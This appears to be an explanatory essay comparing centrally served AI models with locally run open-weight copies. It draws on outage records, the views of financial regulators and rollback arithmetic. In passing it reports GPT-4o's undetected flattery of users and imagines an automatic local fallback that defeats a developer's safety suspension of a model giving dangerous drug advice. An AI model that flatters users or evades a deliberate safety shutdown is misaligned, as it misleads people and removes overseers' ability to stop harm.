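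The argument for central control depends on the operator detecting and fixing faults quickly. OpenAI's alarms went off immediately, but the repair was slower. Engineers had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers, so at 2 am they started reinstalling the system on the affected machines. They had restored everything by 3 pm, more than 15 hours after the trouble began.

At an error rate of 35%, most requests still succeed. If each request had an independent 35% chance of failing, someone who tried three times would have had only about a 4% chance of failing on every attempt. But a program that makes 20 requests in a row for one task would almost never have finished without an error.

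OpenAI had less control over an outage on 23 July 2026, which lasted six hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI (2026) traced it to an infrastructure supplier, whose maintenance system worked on more network equipment than intended and removed routes that carried traffic in and out of one region. OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic elsewhere after about an hour, but only the supplier could undo the maintenance. After it did, its automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic switched on in other regions and blocked legitimate requests. OpenAI then had to ask the supplier to lift those defences. The "one party" in the first argument may therefore be two or three companies, and the company that customers pay may not be able to fix the fault.

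### One change that reaches everyone

A provider that can correct a service for every user at once can also break it for all of them. OpenAI has reported several such failures, each caused by a single central change, and most were short.

On 24 June 2025, a wrong routing rule made most requests to one of OpenAI's main API services fail. Engineers removed the rule after 13 minutes (OpenAI, *Increased errors in the API*, 2025). Two weeks later, a faulty code change disrupted ChatGPT's search for about 35 minutes, and OpenAI rolled it back (OpenAI, *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search*, 2025). In March 2026, a scheduling program ran a large batch of waiting tasks at once, which reduced the capacity of several models for about half an hour (OpenAI, 2026). On 25 July 2026, an incompatible settings update disrupted logins and other functions for 51 minutes and then for another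 34, according to OpenAI (2026).

OpenAI wrote these accounts itself and chose which incidents to explain, so they may not be typical. They do suggest that a central operator usually corrects its mistakes quickly. The June 2025 update took much longer to correct because it broke the network that engineers would normally have used to reach the servers. CrowdStrike's faulty file also broke the channel needed to repair it.

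After the 13-minute failure, OpenAI promised stricter reviews and staged releases for changes to its network settings. A year later, a different kind of settings change disrupted logins. An operator has to apply such precautions to every kind of change that can reach all its users, and it may overlook one kind until it causes an outage.

Some shutdowns of a shared service are deliberate. In June 2026, a government order cut off every customer's access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days, longer than all these outages combined. Whether that counts against central control depends on whether the order was justified, though customers who relied on the model lost access in either case.

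### Three AI companies on the same morning

A customer with accounts at two or three developers might avoid these problems, although ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all failed in America on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once.

Users filed over 340,000 complaints about ChatGPT on Downdetector, a site for reporting outages, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. The article also reported that the coding tool Cursor, which uses models from several companies, had trouble and attributed it to the failures at Grok and Claude. Using several suppliers does not help much if a product needs all of them or is not set up to switch between them automatically.

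Anthropic's first notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), came at 13:26 UTC, about an hour and a half before ChatGPT's trouble started. At 15:25 Anthropic listed only two of its models as still affected, so some customers could have switched to another Claude model. All of its models had recovered by 16:16. OpenAI warned that some people who controlled its Codex coding tool remotely might have to pair their phones with it again, a small repair that OpenAI could not do for them.

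ChannelNews' *AI Outage* reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error and xAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. It says there was no confirmed evidence that one outside supplier had caused all three failures. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the failures overlapped by coincidence or had a hidden common cause.

If each service were down 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be down together by chance for only about half a minute a year. But outages can be linked even without a shared supplier. All three companies are busiest at similar times, and when one service fails, its users may move to the others and overload them. A second supplier is still useful, because most outages affect only one company, but it offers less protection than it would if outages were independent.

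### Banks and their AI suppliers

Financial regulators have studied this dependence closely because one supplier's failure could disrupt many banks. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, draws on surveys of British financial firms in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). In 2024, outside companies had implemented 33% of the firms' uses of AI, up from 17% in 2022. The top three suppliers of AI models made up 44% of those the firms named, up from 18%.

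The same firms rated only about 16% of the uses supplied from outside as highly important to their business, so by their own judgement most outages in 2024 would have been inconvenient rather than dangerous. This may have changed since. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) cites the outlet's own finding that 95% of large financial firms had widely deployed newer AI tools in their data and technology work, although a firm might use such tools widely and still be able to manage without them.

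The FSB is also concerned that customers may find it hard to leave a supplier. Some companies now sell the chips, the cloud service and the model together, which can make switching expensive. But the FSB warns that a bank with too many suppliers may have systems too complex to manage well.

Regulators have not told banks to stop using central services. In a draft summarised in the law firm Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) expects firms to manage their dependence on a few suppliers and to plan how they would keep working without one of them. In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, asked financial institutions to make sure they could recover from disruption and called for their critical suppliers to be resilient, according to Compliance Alliance's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial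 Intelligence (AI) models* (2026).

### Copies that are separate but identical

If a hundred banks each download the same open-weight model and run it on their own computers, no server failure can stop all of them. But if the model misreads a certain kind of news, all hundred may sell the same bonds on the same morning. Running separate copies reduces the risk of relying on a few suppliers but not the risk of many firms using similar models, which the Bank for International Settlements summary *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* lists as a separate risk.

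No bank can easily deal with the second risk alone, since it may not know which model its competitors use. In its response to the FSB's draft, the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry group, also doubted that good practice within individual firms would fully address the danger of many firms' AI systems reacting alike during a crisis.

The freedom to inspect a new version is also less useful for a model than for ordinary software. A programmer can read a change to ordinary code, but nobody can tell from billions of altered numbers that a model has become more flattering. Someone who holds a copy can only test it. OpenAI's own tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o, so a small company with fewer tests would probably have missed it too.

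The freedom to delay an update is valuable because holders who wait can learn from those who did not. Suppose a million people use a model, and an update makes it behave badly. If they all use one service and the developer withdraws the update after four days, the exposure is 96 million copy-hours (a million users for 96 hours each). Now suppose they run their own copies and their installations are spread evenly over a month. If a warning after three days stops all further installations, about 100,000 copies have the fault. The total exposure is then lower than with the shared service as long as the affected holders keep the bad version for less than 40 days on average.

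A central service can get this advantage too by giving an update to a tenth of its users first. If it withdraws the update after four days, the exposure is only 9.6 million copy-hours. Staged release with fast central rollback is therefore better than either arrangement above, but users have to trust the operator to release slowly and to notice the fault. OpenAI failed to notice GPT-4o's flattery in its small trial of the model.

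### Three faults under three arrangements

Whether central control or independent copies are safer depends on what has gone wrong and who runs the model. The times in the table are rough estimates, except those for named cases.

| | API-served model | Open weights run by a hosting company | Open weights run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service stops | The developer and its suppliers repair it, usually in minutes or hours. Delayed work remains. | The host repairs it in about the same time, and customers can move to another host. Delayed work remains. | There is no outside service to lose. Each holder repairs their own machine, in hours or days, while other copies keep running. |
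| An update makes the model behave harmfully | The developer returns everyone to the old version, in about a day for GPT-4o. Decisions people made on bad advice remain. | Each host withdraws the update for its own customers, within hours or days of learning about it. Slower hosts keep serving it. | Each holder goes back to a saved file, in minutes once they know. Holders who never hear of the fault keep it. |
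| Someone discovers a dangerous ability late | The developer blocks it or suspends the model, within hours. Whatever attackers have already obtained remains. | Each host can stop serving the model, within hours if it agrees to. The weights stay public. | Only the holder can act, and there is no deadline. Copies whose holders want the ability remain. |

Local copies do best in the first row and worst in the last. In the middle row, local copies and central control are about equally safe, and the result depends mostly on how quickly people with copies hear about the fault.

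The rows also differ in who is harmed. An outage mainly harms people who chose to depend on the service. If someone uses a local copy to break into a hospital's computers, the attack can harm patients who had no part in choosing how the developer released the model. A company can therefore sensibly prefer local copies for its own work while a government worries about the same release.

How often each kind of harm occurs also matters. OpenAI alone had several outages in the year and a half after June 2025, whereas Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. A comparison based only on past incidents will favour independent copies, because frequent small losses are easier to count than rare large ones.

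### A local model as a fallback

Many users can use both arrangements. A company can use a developer's API every day and keep an open-weight model on its own computers for when the API fails. The FSB notes that storing such models on their own premises makes firms less dependent on particular suppliers, and that small language models need much less computing power to run. In a 2024 Japanese survey it cites, financial firms mentioned open-source options as one way to limit their reliance on a supplier.

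The gain in reliability can be large. If the API is unavailable 0.2% of the time, or about 17.5 hours a year, and the local machine 1% of the time, both will be unavailable at the same time for only about ten minutes a year, provided their failures are independent. They are not independent if employees have to log in to the local model through the service that has failed, or if the documents it needs are in the same cloud.

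The cost of a fallback depends mostly on how good it has to be. A small model may run on a laptop the company already owns. A larger model may need a rented processor, which at $3 an hour costs $26,280 a year to keep ready. If it covers 20 hours of outages a year, that is about $1,300 per hour covered, and a model that needs eight processors costs eight times as much. Renting processors only during an outage would be far cheaper, but many other customers of the failed service might try to rent them at the same time.

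Instructions written for one model may not suit another, so someone also has to test the fallback regularly and install corrections. The FSB points out that firms often have no formal contract for the pre-trained models they use. There may then be nobody obliged to help when one fails. The FSB also observed in 2025 that closed models generally performed better than open ones. A company might therefore use its fallback only for urgent tasks, such as sorting reports of stolen bank cards, and let the rest wait.

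For many people, waiting out an outage is the better choice. On 25 November 2026, some ChatGPT users had errors for four hours and 24 minutes, according to the tracking site IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). A student who wanted help with an essay could have done something else until the errors stopped.

A fallback that starts automatically can also defeat a deliberate shutdown. Suppose a developer suspends a model because it recommends dangerous drug doses. A hospital's program might treat this as an ordinary outage and switch to a small local model. The local model may make the same mistake, or a worse one, and the developer can't see its answers or stop it. Developers could reduce this risk by returning a different error code when they suspend a model for safety reasons. The hospital's program could then switch automatically during an outage but wait for a pharmacist's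 approval after a safety suspension.
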